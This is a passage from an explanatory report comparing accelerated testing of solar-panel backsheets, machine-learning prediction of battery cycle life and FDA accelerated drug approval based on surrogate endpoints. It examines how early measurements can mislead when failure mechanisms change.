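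| C-AST, 84 days | 720 hours | 0.25 MJ/m² | Chemical change, no large cracks |
| C-AST, 184 days | 1,440 hours | 0.50 MJ/m² | Extensive large cracks |

Neither the UV-only sample nor the heat-only sample degraded much, although the first received more than four times as much UV as the panel that cracked and the second spent longer at 90 °C than that panel did. UV does far more damage when the film is hot, and that damage develops into large cracks only under mechanical stress.

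The comparison between 84 and 184 days is less clear, because the first panel's encapsulant blocked UV and the second panel's let it through. The extra 100 days may not be the only reason the second panel cracked.

### Matching the mechanism as well as the crack

A harsh enough test will destroy almost any plastic, so the cracks alone did not show that C-AST was realistic. The researchers compared the laboratory film with film from four panels used in Changshu, China; Rome and Bergamo, Italy; and Tonopah, Arizona. They measured how each sample absorbed infrared light, which reveals the chemical groups in it. Polyamide damaged by UV forms compounds called imides, which moisture then breaks down into carboxylic acids. Signs of these products had increased in both the C-AST and the outdoor samples. The Arizona film had relatively more imide, as expected where there is little moisture to break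 it down.

The laboratory film only partly matched the outdoor films. It cracked over the ribbons, from the outside in. The two outdoor films with large cracks, from Rome and Bergamo, had cracked between the cells, apparently from the inside. The Changshu film had the most chemical damage to its outer surface of the four, but no large cracks yet. Cracks like those in the laboratory film do occur outdoors, as at the Arizona plant, but the study had no outdoor sample of them to analyse, and the researchers recommend examining one.

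Even so, the right way to validate an accelerated test is to compare how panels fail in it with how they fail in use, because a test can cause severe damage by a different mechanism. A common test keeps panels at 85 °C and 85% humidity. When Uličná and colleagues aged backsheets this way for 4,000 hours, the polyester cores fell apart, including the core of the PVF sheet that had lasted well outdoors since the 1980s. In *Acceleration Factors for Combined-Accelerated Stress Testing of Photovoltaic Modules* (2023), Hacke, Owen-Bellini and colleagues calculate that two days of this test do as much water damage to polyester as 25 years in Miami. A buyer who trusted the test might have rejected PVF, the best film in the Arizona plant.

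C-AST has a milder form of the same problem because it does not speed up every mechanism equally. The same group estimates that 184 days of the tropical test equal about nine years of UV damage in Miami but about 215 years of water damage to polyester. The test therefore does not correspond to a single number of years of use, and if a polyester part fails, engineers still have to check whether water would ever do that much damage outdoors.

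### Tests written after the failure

C-AST reproduced the AAA failure when it was already well known, which is much easier than discovering a new one. Standards have also long followed failures. Hacke and colleagues trace the history of potential-induced degradation, a loss of power caused by high voltage between the cells and the frame. Technical papers described panels' susceptibility to it in 1977, but a standard test followed only in 2015, and certification didn't include that test until 2021, after a decade of costly failures. Similarly, after AAA cracked, the IEC standard for backsheets gained a test that stretches aged film.

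C-AST is meant to break this pattern by reproducing weather conditions instead of testing for particular failures. It could in principle reveal a weakness that nobody suspected, but in every use up to 2023 that Hacke and colleagues listed, it reproduced a problem already seen in the field.

PVDF backsheets were also cracking outdoors, but the first version of C-AST did not reproduce the cracks. It imitated a tropical climate, and the moisture kept the PVDF soft enough not to crack. Owen-Bellini, Hacke and colleagues (2020) got it to crack by following 84 days of simulated tropical weather with 42 days of drier and more varied conditions, as they describe in *Advancing reliability assessments of photovoltaic modules and materials using combined-accelerated stress testing*. They knew to look for cracks because of the failures outdoors. If PVDF had been a new material with no record outdoors,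 it would have passed the tropical test.

Other laboratories apply stresses one after another, which takes simpler equipment. PVEL's *Why Test Backsheets* describes a sequence in which a panel spends 1,000 hours in damp heat and then goes through three rounds of UV and rapid temperature changes. A polyamide film known to fail early cracked after one round, much as it had after four years outdoors, while another polyamide film survived all three. PVEL sells this test, but the results at least show that not every polyamide fails it.

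The order of the stresses can matter too. DuraMAT, a US research consortium, found that damp heat followed by light cut the power from the rear of some two-sided panels by up to 17%, a loss that light alone might not have caused. Five stresses can be applied one at a time in 120 orders, so testers have to choose a few, and they naturally choose those that produced the failures they already know.

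### Evidence of warnings before deployment

The one claim of an early warning about AAA-type films comes from DuPont's *Growing PV panel failures and the need for new testing standards*, which says that the company's own tests revealed significant weaknesses in polyamide, PVDF and polyester backsheets as early as 2010. Such a warning would be the solar equivalent of Minnegasco's 1972 report on gas pipe. But DuPont competes with the makers of those films, and the claim would be more convincing with dated test records.

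Researchers have since used C-AST to test newer products. *Failure Analysis of a New Polyamide-Based Fluoropolymer-Free Backsheet* reports that a new polyamide film outlasted both AAA and PVDF in the chamber, then cracked right through. The most likely cause was a change in its core layer, which the manufacturer could try to correct. A buyer would want the test to work this way, but the result does not establish how long the film will last outdoors. Confirming the warning would require leaving some of the unimproved film outside for years.

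Hacke, Kumar and colleagues found in *Examining Light-Induced Degradation with Combined-Accelerated Stress Testing* that C-AST could also expose a weakness in cells that would pass a certification test. New panels lost no power in a light exposure like the one used for certification, but similar panels lost power after C-AST. The result showed that certification could miss this type of degradation, but it did not reveal a new failure, because researchers already knew about this type.

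A simpler test provides the best recent example of a laboratory warning confirmed outdoors. After manufacturers introduced TOPCon cells, now the mainstream type, indoor UV tests showed significant power losses in many panels on the market. In *UV-induced degradation*, Gebhardt, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compared such tests with up to 28 months of outdoor use at five sites. All four panel types they studied, three TOPCon and one of an older design, lost power in both settings. The indoor tests slightly overestimated the losses in the TOPCon panels.

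That agreement depended on exposing the panels to strong light before measuring them. Panels damaged by UV lose extra power while they are stored in the dark and recover it after a few minutes of strong light. When the laboratory skipped this step, one type appeared to have lost 6.5% of its power, nearly three times the 2.2% gap between the same panels and new ones in their first week outdoors.

The UV test gave a warning early in the panels' lives, although many were already on sale. Certification could have missed the problem. Dana Kern of NREL said in pv magazine's *NREL researchers quantify UV-induced degradation levels in TOPCon solar cells* (2026) that UV exposure is "severely under-represented" in existing qualification tests. PVEL's *Ultraviolet Induced Degradation* reports that some panel types lost as much as 8% of their power in their first year in California, mainly because of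 UV.

*Combined-Accelerated Stress Testing of Photovoltaic Materials* (2026), from NLR (formerly NREL), states that C-AST identifies failure mechanisms that single-stress tests miss. The AAA results support this, but there is still little evidence that it can do so before a product fails in the field. The next problem may also not involve a backsheet. The German owner replaced the cracked panels with ones that have glass on both sides, and the International Energy Agency's solar research programme (IEA PVPS, 2025) reports that the thin glass in some new panels of this kind breaks at high and unpredictable rates.

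## Machine-learning predictions of battery life

Battery researchers can wear out a product within months, which makers of pipe and solar panels cannot do. A laboratory that charges and discharges a lithium-ion cell around the clock, at two hours a cycle, completes 1,000 cycles in 83 days. Researchers therefore have hundreds of complete life histories for training models, and they can soon check the models' predictions against the results. Recent models predict the lives of laboratory cells with average errors of roughly 7% to 15%. But a battery that stores electricity for the grid may have to last 20 years, and much of what ages it over that time does not occur in a fast laboratory test.

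### From the first cycles to the last

Lithium-ion cells hold less charge as they age. Researchers usually define a cell's *cycle life* as the number of charge and discharge cycles it completes before its capacity falls to 80% of the original value. Capacity barely changes in the first cycles, so researchers look for earlier signs of ageing in the voltage. A cell's voltage falls as it empties, and a tester can plot how much charge the cell has delivered by the time it reaches each voltage. Ageing changes the shape of this curve before capacity falls much. A common input to prediction models, written ΔQ(V), is the difference between a cell's curves at cycle 10 and cycle 100. Researchers train a model on worn-out cells to find which differences go with a short life, then use it to predict the life of a cell that has completed only its first cycles.

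The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute percentage error:

MAPE = (100 / n) × Σ |predicted life − actual life| / actual life

Here n is the number of test cells. Predicting 1,100 cycles for a cell that lasts 1,000 is a 10% error. But nine cells with 5% errors and one with a 55% error also average 10%, so the average alone gives little idea of the worst cases.

In 2019 Severson and colleagues made the approach well known with a set of 124 commercial cells. Their model had a test error of 9.1%, according to Patil (2026) in *Battery Lifetime Prediction using Data-driven Modeling Approaches*. This was a good result, because the cells' lives ranged from 150 to 2,300 cycles. But all 124 were the same small product with the same chemistry (lithium iron phosphate and graphite), and the laboratory kept them at 30 °C, according to *Improved Battery Cycle Life Prediction Using a Hybrid Data‐Driven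 Model*. The test cells closely resembled the training cells. BatLiNet, a later model trained only on cells of this chemistry, had errors of 50% or more on six of 12 data sets, where data were scarce or conditions very different.

### Predicting the life of a new design

Manufacturers want predictions for battery designs that have no history yet. Discovery Learning, a system published in *Nature* in 2026, makes these predictions using three AI agents. *AI tool predicts battery cycle life with just a few days' data* (University of Michigan Engineering, 2026) describes the agents as a learner, an interpreter and an oracle. *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation*, a preprint by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), explains how they work together.

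The Learner first chooses the combinations of cell and test conditions that would be most informative, and engineers build those cells and run them for 50 cycles. The Interpreter fits a physical simulation to each cell's voltage and current to estimate 14 physical quantities, such as how fast lithium moves through an electrode, and how much each changed over the 50 cycles. The Oracle, trained on data from older cells, predicts each new cell's cycle life from these estimates. The Learner then uses the predictions as if they were measurements to estimate the lives of the remaining cells, which engineers do not have to build.

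The researchers trained the Oracle only on small cylindrical cells, then used it to predict the lives of 123 flat pouch cells with at least 20 times the capacity and several newer electrode materials. They sorted the pouch cells into 37 groups by design and test conditions. With early data from every cell, the Oracle's average error was 6.4% for the groups and 9.1% for individual cells. The 9.1% error equals the 2019 result, although these cells differed far more from the training cells. The full system used early data from only 63 of the cells, and its error for the groups was 7.2%.

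For the 11 groups without early data, the average error was 7.4%, hardly worse than the 7.1% for the others. But the root-mean-squared error, which gives more weight to large misses, was 142 cycles instead of 56. Either a few predictions were badly wrong, or the misses fell on long-lived cells, where the same percentage amounts to more cycles. The Learner usually selected up to 70% of the groups within each cell type, so it was mostly predicting how a type it had already sampled would fare at other temperatures and charging speeds, rather than how a wholly new design would fare.

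Zhang and colleagues calculate that the system cuts testing from nearly four years to 33 days in a laboratory that can test only eight cells at a time. With a tester for every cell, it would still cut testing from 83 days to about four. The battery company Farasis Energy USA funded the work and supplied the cells, and some of its staff are co-authors.

### One model for many kinds of battery

Researchers in Guangzhou and Hong Kong published the Pretrained Battery Transformer (PBT) in September 2026. It is a *foundation model*, meaning that developers train it once on varied data and then adapt it to particular uses. *Pretrained battery transformer (PBT)* (2026) uses data from 977 batteries aged under 532 conditions, 418 of which have data from only one battery.

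PBT takes the voltage and current from up to 100 early cycles, and a written description of the battery and how the laboratory used it. A language model converts the description into numbers, which help determine the weight given to each of PBT's many small networks, called experts. Fixed rules also exclude experts that do not match the battery's electrode materials, shape or temperature. Similar batteries therefore share experts, so PBT can learn more from scarce data.

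The researchers trained the general version on 60% of the batteries in each of 13 lithium-ion data sets, tuned it on another 20% and tested it on the rest. Its average error on the test batteries was 15.1%. Adapting it separately to 12 of the data sets reduced this to 13.7%. That is higher than Discovery Learning's error, but the two systems were tested on different batteries, so the figures do not show which is better.

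The test batteries covered 60 conditions that also appeared in the training or tuning data and 55 that did not. Adaptation reduced the error by 12.8% for the familiar conditions but by only 6.6% for the unfamiliar ones. A change in any one of ten factors counts as a new condition, so even a well-known cell with a slightly different charging schedule would be classed as unfamiliar.

*Artificial Intelligence for Instability in Inorganic Perovskites*, the review of solar-cell materials, warns that splitting data randomly into training and test sets can greatly overstate how well a model will transfer. It recommends withholding whole batches, laboratories or test protocols from training. By that standard, Discovery Learning had a harder test than PBT's main one, because its test cells came from a manufacturer not represented in the training data, while PBT was tested on batteries from the same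 data sets used to train it.

The general PBT model had high errors when the researchers applied it directly to sodium-ion cells, zinc-ion cells and large industrial lithium-ion cells. After further training on a limited number of worn-out cells of each kind, its errors were 19% to 42% lower than those of the best competing model. A company with a new chemistry would therefore have to wear out some of its own cells first, which brings back part of the wait that the model was meant to remove.

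### Steady loss that suddenly speeds up

Some cells lose capacity slowly for hundreds of cycles and then fail quickly. Battery researchers call the turning point a *knee*, and it resembles the bend in the strength curve of polyethylene pipe. Anyone who extends the early trend can overestimate how long a cell will last.

Most of the pouch cells in the Discovery Learning test went from steady to accelerating capacity loss, whereas most of the training cells did not. The system performed well despite this difference, but the researchers set the end of life at 90% of initial capacity, not the usual 80%. Suppose a cell loses 2% of its initial capacity every 100 cycles and reaches 90% at cycle 500. If the loss stays steady, the cell reaches 80% at cycle 1,000. If the loss becomes four times as fast at cycle 500, the cell reaches 80% at cycle 625. Even perfect predictions of the first 500 cycles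 might not show which of these will happen.

Early data may contain some warning of a knee. In *Continuous ageing trajectory representations for knee-aware lifetime prediction of lithium-ion batteries*, Pregowska and Marynowicz (2026) studied more than 250 laboratory cells and found correlations of 0.75 to 0.84 between the start of the knee and the end of life. They calculated these correlations from complete histories, but a forecaster has to act before the knee appears. Their separate models of early data became useful after 5 to 20 cycles, but they write that knees are still poorly understood, especially across different data sets.

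### Laboratory cycling and real use

Laboratories traditionally discharge cells at a constant current, but a car draws power in bursts and is then parked. *Dynamic cycling enhances battery lifetime* (Geslin, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two patterns at the same average current and over the same voltage range. Cells on realistic driving profiles lasted up to 38% more full cycles, so the standard test had underestimated battery life. For a typical car, the underestimate could be as much as 195,000 kilometres of driving. The group's *Erratum* (2025) corrected the unit from miles to kilometres.

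AFMA's *New Study Finds EV Batteries May Last 40% Longer Than Expected* reports that the researchers cycled 92 commercial cells in a laboratory over two years. Only the pattern of current came from real driving, although Technology Networks' *Real World Data Shows EV Batteries Outperform Lab Predictions* makes the study sound like evidence from cars on the road.

Another laboratory experiment had the opposite result. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Chemistry-aware battery degradation prediction under simulated real-world cyclic protocols*, put 151 cells through randomly varying loads based on aggressive motorway driving. Cells lost capacity faster under these loads than under constant power with the same average, so a buyer cannot simply add 38% to every laboratory estimate. The severity of the tests may explain much of the disagreement. The Stanford group used average currents that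 would empty a cell in two to ten hours, while Li and colleagues discharged most of their cells rapidly and recharged them within an hour.

The random loads also made the ΔQ(V) method inaccurate. When Li and colleagues applied it to their cells, the average error was about 75%. Their own model was much more accurate, but it needed 50 cycles of data, so they excluded 56 cells that had fallen to 80% capacity before then. These made up more than a third of the cells and were the shortest-lived, which a buyer would most want to avoid.

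Data from vehicles in service are scarcer and harder to interpret than laboratory data. *Quantifying the Gap Between Laboratory Battery Test Patterns and Field Duty Profiles* (Zhao and Træholt, 2026) compared laboratory cells with a fleet of electric vehicles whose batteries had similar chemistry. The laboratory cells kept 81.3% of their capacity under standard cycling and 86.5% under a driving profile, while the median for the fleet was 88.9%. The batteries were not the same age, so these figures do not show that laboratory tests are too harsh. Even the two laboratory figures were taken at different points, the fifteenth periodic check for standard cycling and the ninth for the driving profile. Within the fleet, battery health differed considerably between vehicles that had covered similar distances.

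The fleet vehicles also covered a median of 137 kilometres a day, or about 50,000 a year, which suggests taxis more than family cars. Batteries age over time even when nobody uses them. Geslin told Technology Networks that for people who mostly leave their cars parked, time becomes a more important cause of ageing than cycling. A fast laboratory test leaves out most of that time, and data from a heavily used fleet is a poor substitute for data from cars that are mostly parked.

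Many models are also hard to use in vehicles because they need a complete charge or discharge under controlled conditions, while the median charging session in the fleet began at 38% and ended at 96%. *Machine learning bridging battery field data and laboratory data* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes reconstructing the missing laboratory curves from two quick electrical measurements. On 76 test cells, the reconstructed charging curves had an average error of 4.7%. However, the "field" measurements in this test also came from laboratory cells, at other temperatures or levels of charge, so the method still needs a trial in vehicles.

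### What a 10% error means for a 20-year warranty

Suppose a buyer wants a storage battery that will still have 80% of its capacity after 20 years of one full cycle a day, or 7,300 cycles. The supplier predicts 8,000 cycles, using a model with an average error of 10% on held-out laboratory cells.

Even if the 10% average error applies to this battery, the margin is small. If the errors are unbiased and normally distributed, that average corresponds to a standard deviation of about 12.5%. With no other information, the chance that the battery falls short of 7,300 cycles is then about 22%. To reduce that risk to 5%, the buyer would need a prediction of about 8,800 cycles.

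The buyer also has to ask what causes the 10% error. Error from random differences between cells will partly average out in an installation with thousands of them. But if the model's estimate is wrong for the whole design, its predictions will be off in the same direction for every cell, including those sold to other customers.

There is little reason to think the 10% applies. The longest-lived battery in PBT's data lasted 4,999 cycles, equivalent to less than 14 years of daily use. A prediction of 8,000 cycles is therefore an extrapolation, and PBT's test error was measured only on batteries with shorter lives.

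The gap in calendar time is bigger. At two hours a cycle, a laboratory could complete all 7,300 cycles in about 20 months, so even a full test would cover less than a tenth of the 20 years. Suppose the model correctly predicts that 8,000 cycles will reduce the battery's capacity by 20%, or about 0.9% a year at one cycle a day. If the battery also loses 0.5% of its original capacity each year through aging, it will reach 80% after about 14 years, rather than the 22 expected from cycling alone.

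The prediction is more useful for rejecting batteries than for accepting them. If the model had predicted 4,000 cycles, the buyer could reasonably turn the design down for this job, because even adding the full 38% from the Stanford experiment would give only 5,520 cycles. A prediction of 8,000 cycles justifies further testing, including tests of cells at rest, but not relying on the battery for 20 years.

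A warranty moves some of this risk to the supplier, and Patil suggests that manufacturers use the uncertainty in their predictions to decide how long a warranty to offer. They need to know the uncertainty over 20 years of use, which the prediction error measured on laboratory cells does not provide. The buyer also needs the supplier to stay in business that long, and the maker of the AAA solar backsheets did not.

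### When a model should decline to extrapolate

If a model predicts 8,000 cycles with the same stated error for a familiar cell and for a new chemistry, the buyer cannot see what matters most, which is that the second prediction is less reliable. Under the perovskite review's rule against extrapolating across a poorly understood change of mechanism, the model would give a wider range for the new chemistry, or no estimate where the evidence is too weak.

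The review attributes the uncertainty to three sources: noisy measurements and differences between devices, the choice of model, and the model's use under unfamiliar conditions or with unfamiliar manufacturing methods. Testing more cells of the same kind reduces uncertainty from the first source but does little to reduce it from the third. The error on held-out laboratory cells mostly reflects the first two.

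The review recommends tying predictions to physical quantities, such as reaction rates and the energy barriers that slow reactions, to help judge whether a mechanism is about to change. If heat speeds up a known reaction by the expected amount, a hot test is probably accelerating the same process; otherwise, another process may have taken over. Improving a product can also change the mechanism. In one experiment the review describes, researchers stabilised the bulk of a perovskite solar cell, and deterioration at the interfaces between its layers then became a major limit on its life.

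The model should also report which measurement would reduce its uncertainty most. For the storage battery, it might predict a life of 3,000 to 9,000 cycles and recommend storing charged cells at several temperatures for a year. This is less convenient than a single number, but the buyer learns which test to request next.

Current battery models can only partly indicate when their predictions are unreliable. PBT accepts a written description of any battery, so it will make a prediction even for a chemistry absent from its training data. Its developers estimated uncertainty by running the model repeatedly with random parts switched off and measuring how much the predictions varied. The predictions generally varied more where the model was less accurate. But every run relies on training data from the same batteries, so the runs can all produce similar wrong predictions if none of those batteries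 aged in the way the new one will.

Declining too often would make a model useless, and a strict version of the rule might rule out nearly every 20-year prediction. Suppliers also have a commercial reason to prefer narrow ranges. A buyer can check for both faults by withholding an entire chemistry from training and counting how many actual lives fall within the model's stated ranges. The ranges should be well calibrated but narrow enough to guide a decision. The PBT paper leaves systematic checks of this kind to future work. Its sodium-ion and zinc-ion cells would be a good place to start, because the general model is already known to predict their lives badly.

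## Drugs approved on surrogate endpoints

A patient with a fatal disease may have no other treatment and little time to wait. The United States therefore lets companies sell some drugs on the evidence of an early surrogate measurement, provided that they then run a trial to find out whether the drug helps. Makers of gas pipe and solar backsheets had no such requirement. The drug trials have produced decades of results, which show how often the early measurement was right and how long it took to remove drugs when it was wrong.

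### Permission to sell, with a duty to confirm

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally approves a drug after trials that measure how patients feel, function or survive, or that use a surrogate with a strong record of predicting those outcomes. A faster route, *accelerated approval*, dates from 1992 and grew out of the HIV epidemic. It covers drugs for serious conditions, and the law requires only that the surrogate be "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", according to the FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025). The maker must also run a confirmatory trial. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trial succeeds and can withdraw it if the trial fails. Each approval covers one *indication*, meaning the use of a drug for a particular disease, so a company can lose one indication and keep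 selling the drug for others.

The "reasonably likely" standard gives the FDA a lot of discretion. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026), a white paper from the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), describes the 2016 approval of Exondys 51 for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease in which boys lack the muscle protein dystrophin. Key FDA staff thought a drug would need to raise dystrophin to at least 10% of the normal level to make a benefit likely. Exondys 51 raised it to less than 1%, and the FDA approved the drug anyway.

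### CAST: steadier hearts and more deaths

Three years before accelerated approval existed, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed how badly a sensible surrogate can fail. People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts produce many extra beats. Encainide and flecainide suppress those beats, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. CAST tested whether they did.

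The investigators first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients who had at least six extra beats an hour. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), the drugs suppressed the beats in 1,727 of them, and only these patients entered the main comparison, where they were randomly assigned to keep taking a drug or get a placebo. As judged by the surrogate, the treatment had therefore already worked in every patient in the comparison.

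The investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide early. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) reports the final count: 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Most of the extra deaths were caused by the disturbed heart rhythms that the drugs were supposed to prevent, which killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

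Ordinary practice would probably not have exposed the extra deaths. Non-fatal heart problems were equally common in both groups, so doctors would have had no milder warning sign. A doctor with 20 such patients would have expected 0.7 deaths in ten months without the drugs and 1.7 with them, a difference no one could detect from experience. In 1991 the investigators still did not know how the drugs had caused the extra deaths, but the comparison with placebo was enough to show that patients like these should not be given them.

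*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, argues that doctors have wrongly extended CAST's result from recent heart attack patients to people with quite different heart conditions, for whom there was no direct evidence. If the review is right, this was also extrapolation, though on the side of caution.

### Why a correlation between patients is not enough

Patients with extra heartbeats were more likely to die, but that did not establish whether removing the extra beats would lower their risk. A made-up example shows why.

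Suppose 100 patients have a mild cancer and 100 have a severe one. On standard treatment, tumours shrink in 60 of the mild cases and 20 of the severe ones, and 80 of the mild cases and 30 of the severe ones are alive after five years. Suppose also that, within each group, shrinkage makes no difference to survival. Then 68% of the patients whose tumours shrank will survive five years, against 47% of the rest, because most of those whose tumours shrank had mild disease. A new drug could shrink tumours in 60% of patients instead of 40% and leave survival unchanged at 55%. A model trained on hospital records would learn the correlation and predict survival quite well, but its predictions would not show whether shrinking a tumour prolongs life.

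Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, give two further reasons for the gap. A drug may affect survival other than through the surrogate, for example by poisoning some patients while it shrinks their tumours. Doctors may also respond to the surrogate by giving stronger treatment to patients whose tumours have not shrunk. If those patients then live as long as the others, a drug that shrinks more tumours will show no advantage in survival.

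Validating a surrogate therefore takes many randomised trials. For each trial *i*, statisticians calculate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, Sᵢ, and its effect on the final outcome, Tᵢ. They then fit a line through the trials:

Tᵢ = a + b × Sᵢ + error

The usual summary is R², the share of the variation in T between trials that S accounts for. The effect on the surrogate in the next trial gives a good estimate of the effect on the outcome if R² is near 1, and almost no information about it if R² is near 0.

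Two surrogates for breast cancer show how much results on the two tests can differ. One is *pathological complete response*, which means that no invasive cancer is found at surgery after drug treatment. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others. Yet R² across the trials was 0.03, so a treatment's effect on the response rate barely predicted its effect on relapse or death. The other surrogate is *disease-free survival*, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. In eight trials of treatment after surgery for HER2-positive breast cancer, with 21,480 patients, it correlated strongly with overall survival in individuals, and R² across trials was 0.85 after the analysts left out one outlying trial. It also gives results much sooner, since a fifth of these patients had relapsed or died after about six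 years, but it took 13 years for a fifth to die.

The FDA accepts complete response for accelerated approval but requires evidence on long-term outcomes before full approval. Buyse and colleagues call this position ambiguous because nobody has shown that the surrogate works across trials, though they consider it clinically tenable.

Even a good surrogate can stop working. In advanced bowel cancer, a drug's effect on *progression-free survival*, the time until the tumour grows or the patient dies, once predicted its effect on overall survival almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98 in ten trials. In a later analysis of 22 trials, the R² was 0.46. By then, patients had better treatments after their tumours grew, so the first drug mattered less to how long they lived. The relationship can also fail for a drug that works in a new way, much as the straight line for gas pipe stopped holding when a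 new failure mechanism appeared.

Regulators don't always insist on the trial-level test. In 2024 the FDA asked its cancer advisers about using *minimal residual disease*, tiny traces of cancer left after treatment, as a surrogate in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The advisers voted in favour, although the FDA's analysis had found no association with overall survival across trials (McIntyre, 2024, *Has the FDA lost the plot on surrogate endpoints?*). McIntyre also describes a myeloma trial in which the treatment cut the rate of progression or death by 42%, but the rate of death alone was 19% higher than on placebo.

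### How often trials confirmed a benefit

Estimates of the pathway's success depend mostly on what counts as success. Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues (2022), who all worked for the drug company Amgen, counted conversions to regular approval in *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*. They found that half of all accelerated approvals had been converted, in a median of 3.2 years, and called the programme largely successful.

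*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, JAMA, 2024) examined whether patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. The FDA granted accelerated approval to 129 cancer indications from 2013 to 2023, and 46 of these had more than five years of follow-up. AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate End Points in FDA Accelerated Approvals* (2025) reports the results of a later JAMA letter, which covered all 50 products for diseases other than cancer that gained accelerated approval from 2013 to 2024, including 12 vaccines. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) examined only survival, for 90 cancer indications.

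| Approvals | Source | Number | Converted | Withdrawn | Still pending | Benefit to patients shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, 2013–2017 | Liu and colleagues | 46 | 29 | 10 | 7 | 20 (survival or quality of life) |
| Other diseases, 2013–2024 | AJMC | 50 | 19 | 3 | 28 | 9 (converted on clinical outcomes) |
| Cancer, 2012–2020 | Naci and colleagues | 90 | 51 | 16 | 23 | 27 (survival only) |

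Of the older cancer indications, 63% received full approval, but only 43% had been shown to help patients live longer or better. Another 41% had shown no such improvement, and the rest still had no results after a median of 6.3 years.

The low figure for other diseases partly reflects the many confirmatory trials that were not yet due. The pending products had been on sale for a median of 3.7 years, while companies had planned to take a median of 4.6 years to submit their trials. But pending drugs may not do as well as those already decided. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* reports that confirmatory trials showing a high clinical benefit took a median of 2.34 years, compared with 3.91 years for the others. Because favorable results tend to arrive sooner, an early tally makes the pathway look better than it is.

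Drugs that fail seem to be leaving the market sooner. For the 46 older cancer indications, the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 as the approvals became more recent. Some of that fall comes from the method, because the data ended in 2023 and so could not include a drug approved in 2017 that took 9.9 years to withdraw.

### Full approval on another surrogate

The gap between 63% and 43% exists because a confirmatory trial need not measure survival or quality of life. Typically, a cancer drug gets accelerated approval because it shrinks tumours in a certain share of patients. The company then runs a larger trial that measures progression-free survival, and the FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the drug delays progression. Delayed progression is stronger evidence than shrinkage alone and may well spare patients symptoms, but it is still a surrogate for living longer.

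Of the 48 conversions that Liu and colleagues examined, the FDA based 19 on overall survival, 21 on progression-free survival and seven on tumour response, with or without a measure of how long the response lasted. It granted the remaining one despite a negative trial. According to McIntyre, none of the 28 conversions from 2013 to 2020 were based on tumour response, but seven of the 19 from 2021 to 2023 were.

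One of these drugs, capmatinib, gained accelerated approval for lung cancer in 2020 based on the share of patients whose tumours shrank and how long the shrinkage lasted. Two years later the FDA converted this to full approval based on the same two measures from the same study, which had grown from 97 patients to 160 and had no control group. The additional patients made the response rate more precise but provided no evidence on whether response predicts survival. Outside cancer, ten of the 19 conversions in the JAMA letter also relied on surrogates, and seven products used the same endpoint for full approval as for accelerated approval.

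Steve Usdin of the trade publication BioCentury rightly objected to these studies that a lack of survival data does not prove that a drug fails to prolong life. In some trials, patients in the control group switch to the new drug once their tumours grow, which hides part of its effect on survival. Some surrogates are also sufficient on their own. In chronic myeloid leukaemia, as McIntyre notes, researchers have validated certain genetic and molecular responses as predictors of survival, and the FDA accepts them for regular approval, so it is too harsh to count conversions based on them as unproven.

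If the FDA converts an accelerated approval to a regular one based on a weak surrogate, it may never get the missing data on clinical benefit. Cliff told AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) that the agency "relinquishes significant leverage" when it converts an approval. Liu similarly told Craven (2025), in *Study*, that the company no longer has to run a trial of clinical benefit and has little reason to volunteer for one that might fail.

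Accelerated approval at least makes the uncertainty explicit. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a study of 385 approvals of adult cancer drugs from 2006 to 2025. Most were regular approvals that relied on surrogates to extend a drug to new uses, so they did not carry accelerated approval's requirement to confirm the benefit.

### Makena, 2011 to 2023

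Makena was a weekly injection of a synthetic hormone, meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already had a premature baby. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in February 2011 based on a trial of 463 women. Of those who received the drug, 37% gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. Birth before 37 weeks was a surrogate for the outcomes that mattered, death and serious illness in babies.

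The confirmatory trial, PROLONG, enrolled about 1,700 women, and its results came out in March 2019, eight years after the approval. Death or serious complications affected 5.6% of the babies in the Makena group and 5.0% in the placebo group. Makena also failed to delay birth, with 11.0% of women on the drug and 11.5% on placebo giving birth before 35 weeks. Unlike the drugs in CAST, it had failed on the surrogate itself. The effect in the first trial may have been a fluke or specific to the women in it. The company favored the second explanation, arguing that PROLONG had enrolled mostly women outside the United States, who were at lower risk.

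In October 2019 the FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawing Makena. A year later the FDA's drug centre formally proposed withdrawal, and the company contested it. At a hearing in October 2022, a panel voted 14 to 1 against keeping the drug on sale, and the FDA withdrew the approval in April 2023. Kaltenboeck and colleagues calculate that the contested process alone took 30 months. Doctors could prescribe Makena for 12 years, the last four of them after it had failed the trial meant to test whether it worked.

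Companies have appealed the FDA's proposals to withdraw accelerated approvals only three times. The first appeal concerned Avastin, which the FDA approved for breast cancer in 2008. Confirmatory trials failed to show a benefit, and the FDA proposed withdrawing the approval in late 2010 but took 11 months to do so. Delay is common even without an appeal. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025) cites a study of four withdrawn cancer indications, in which withdrawal came between one and 47 months after the first public report of a failed trial.

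### The powers Congress added in 2022

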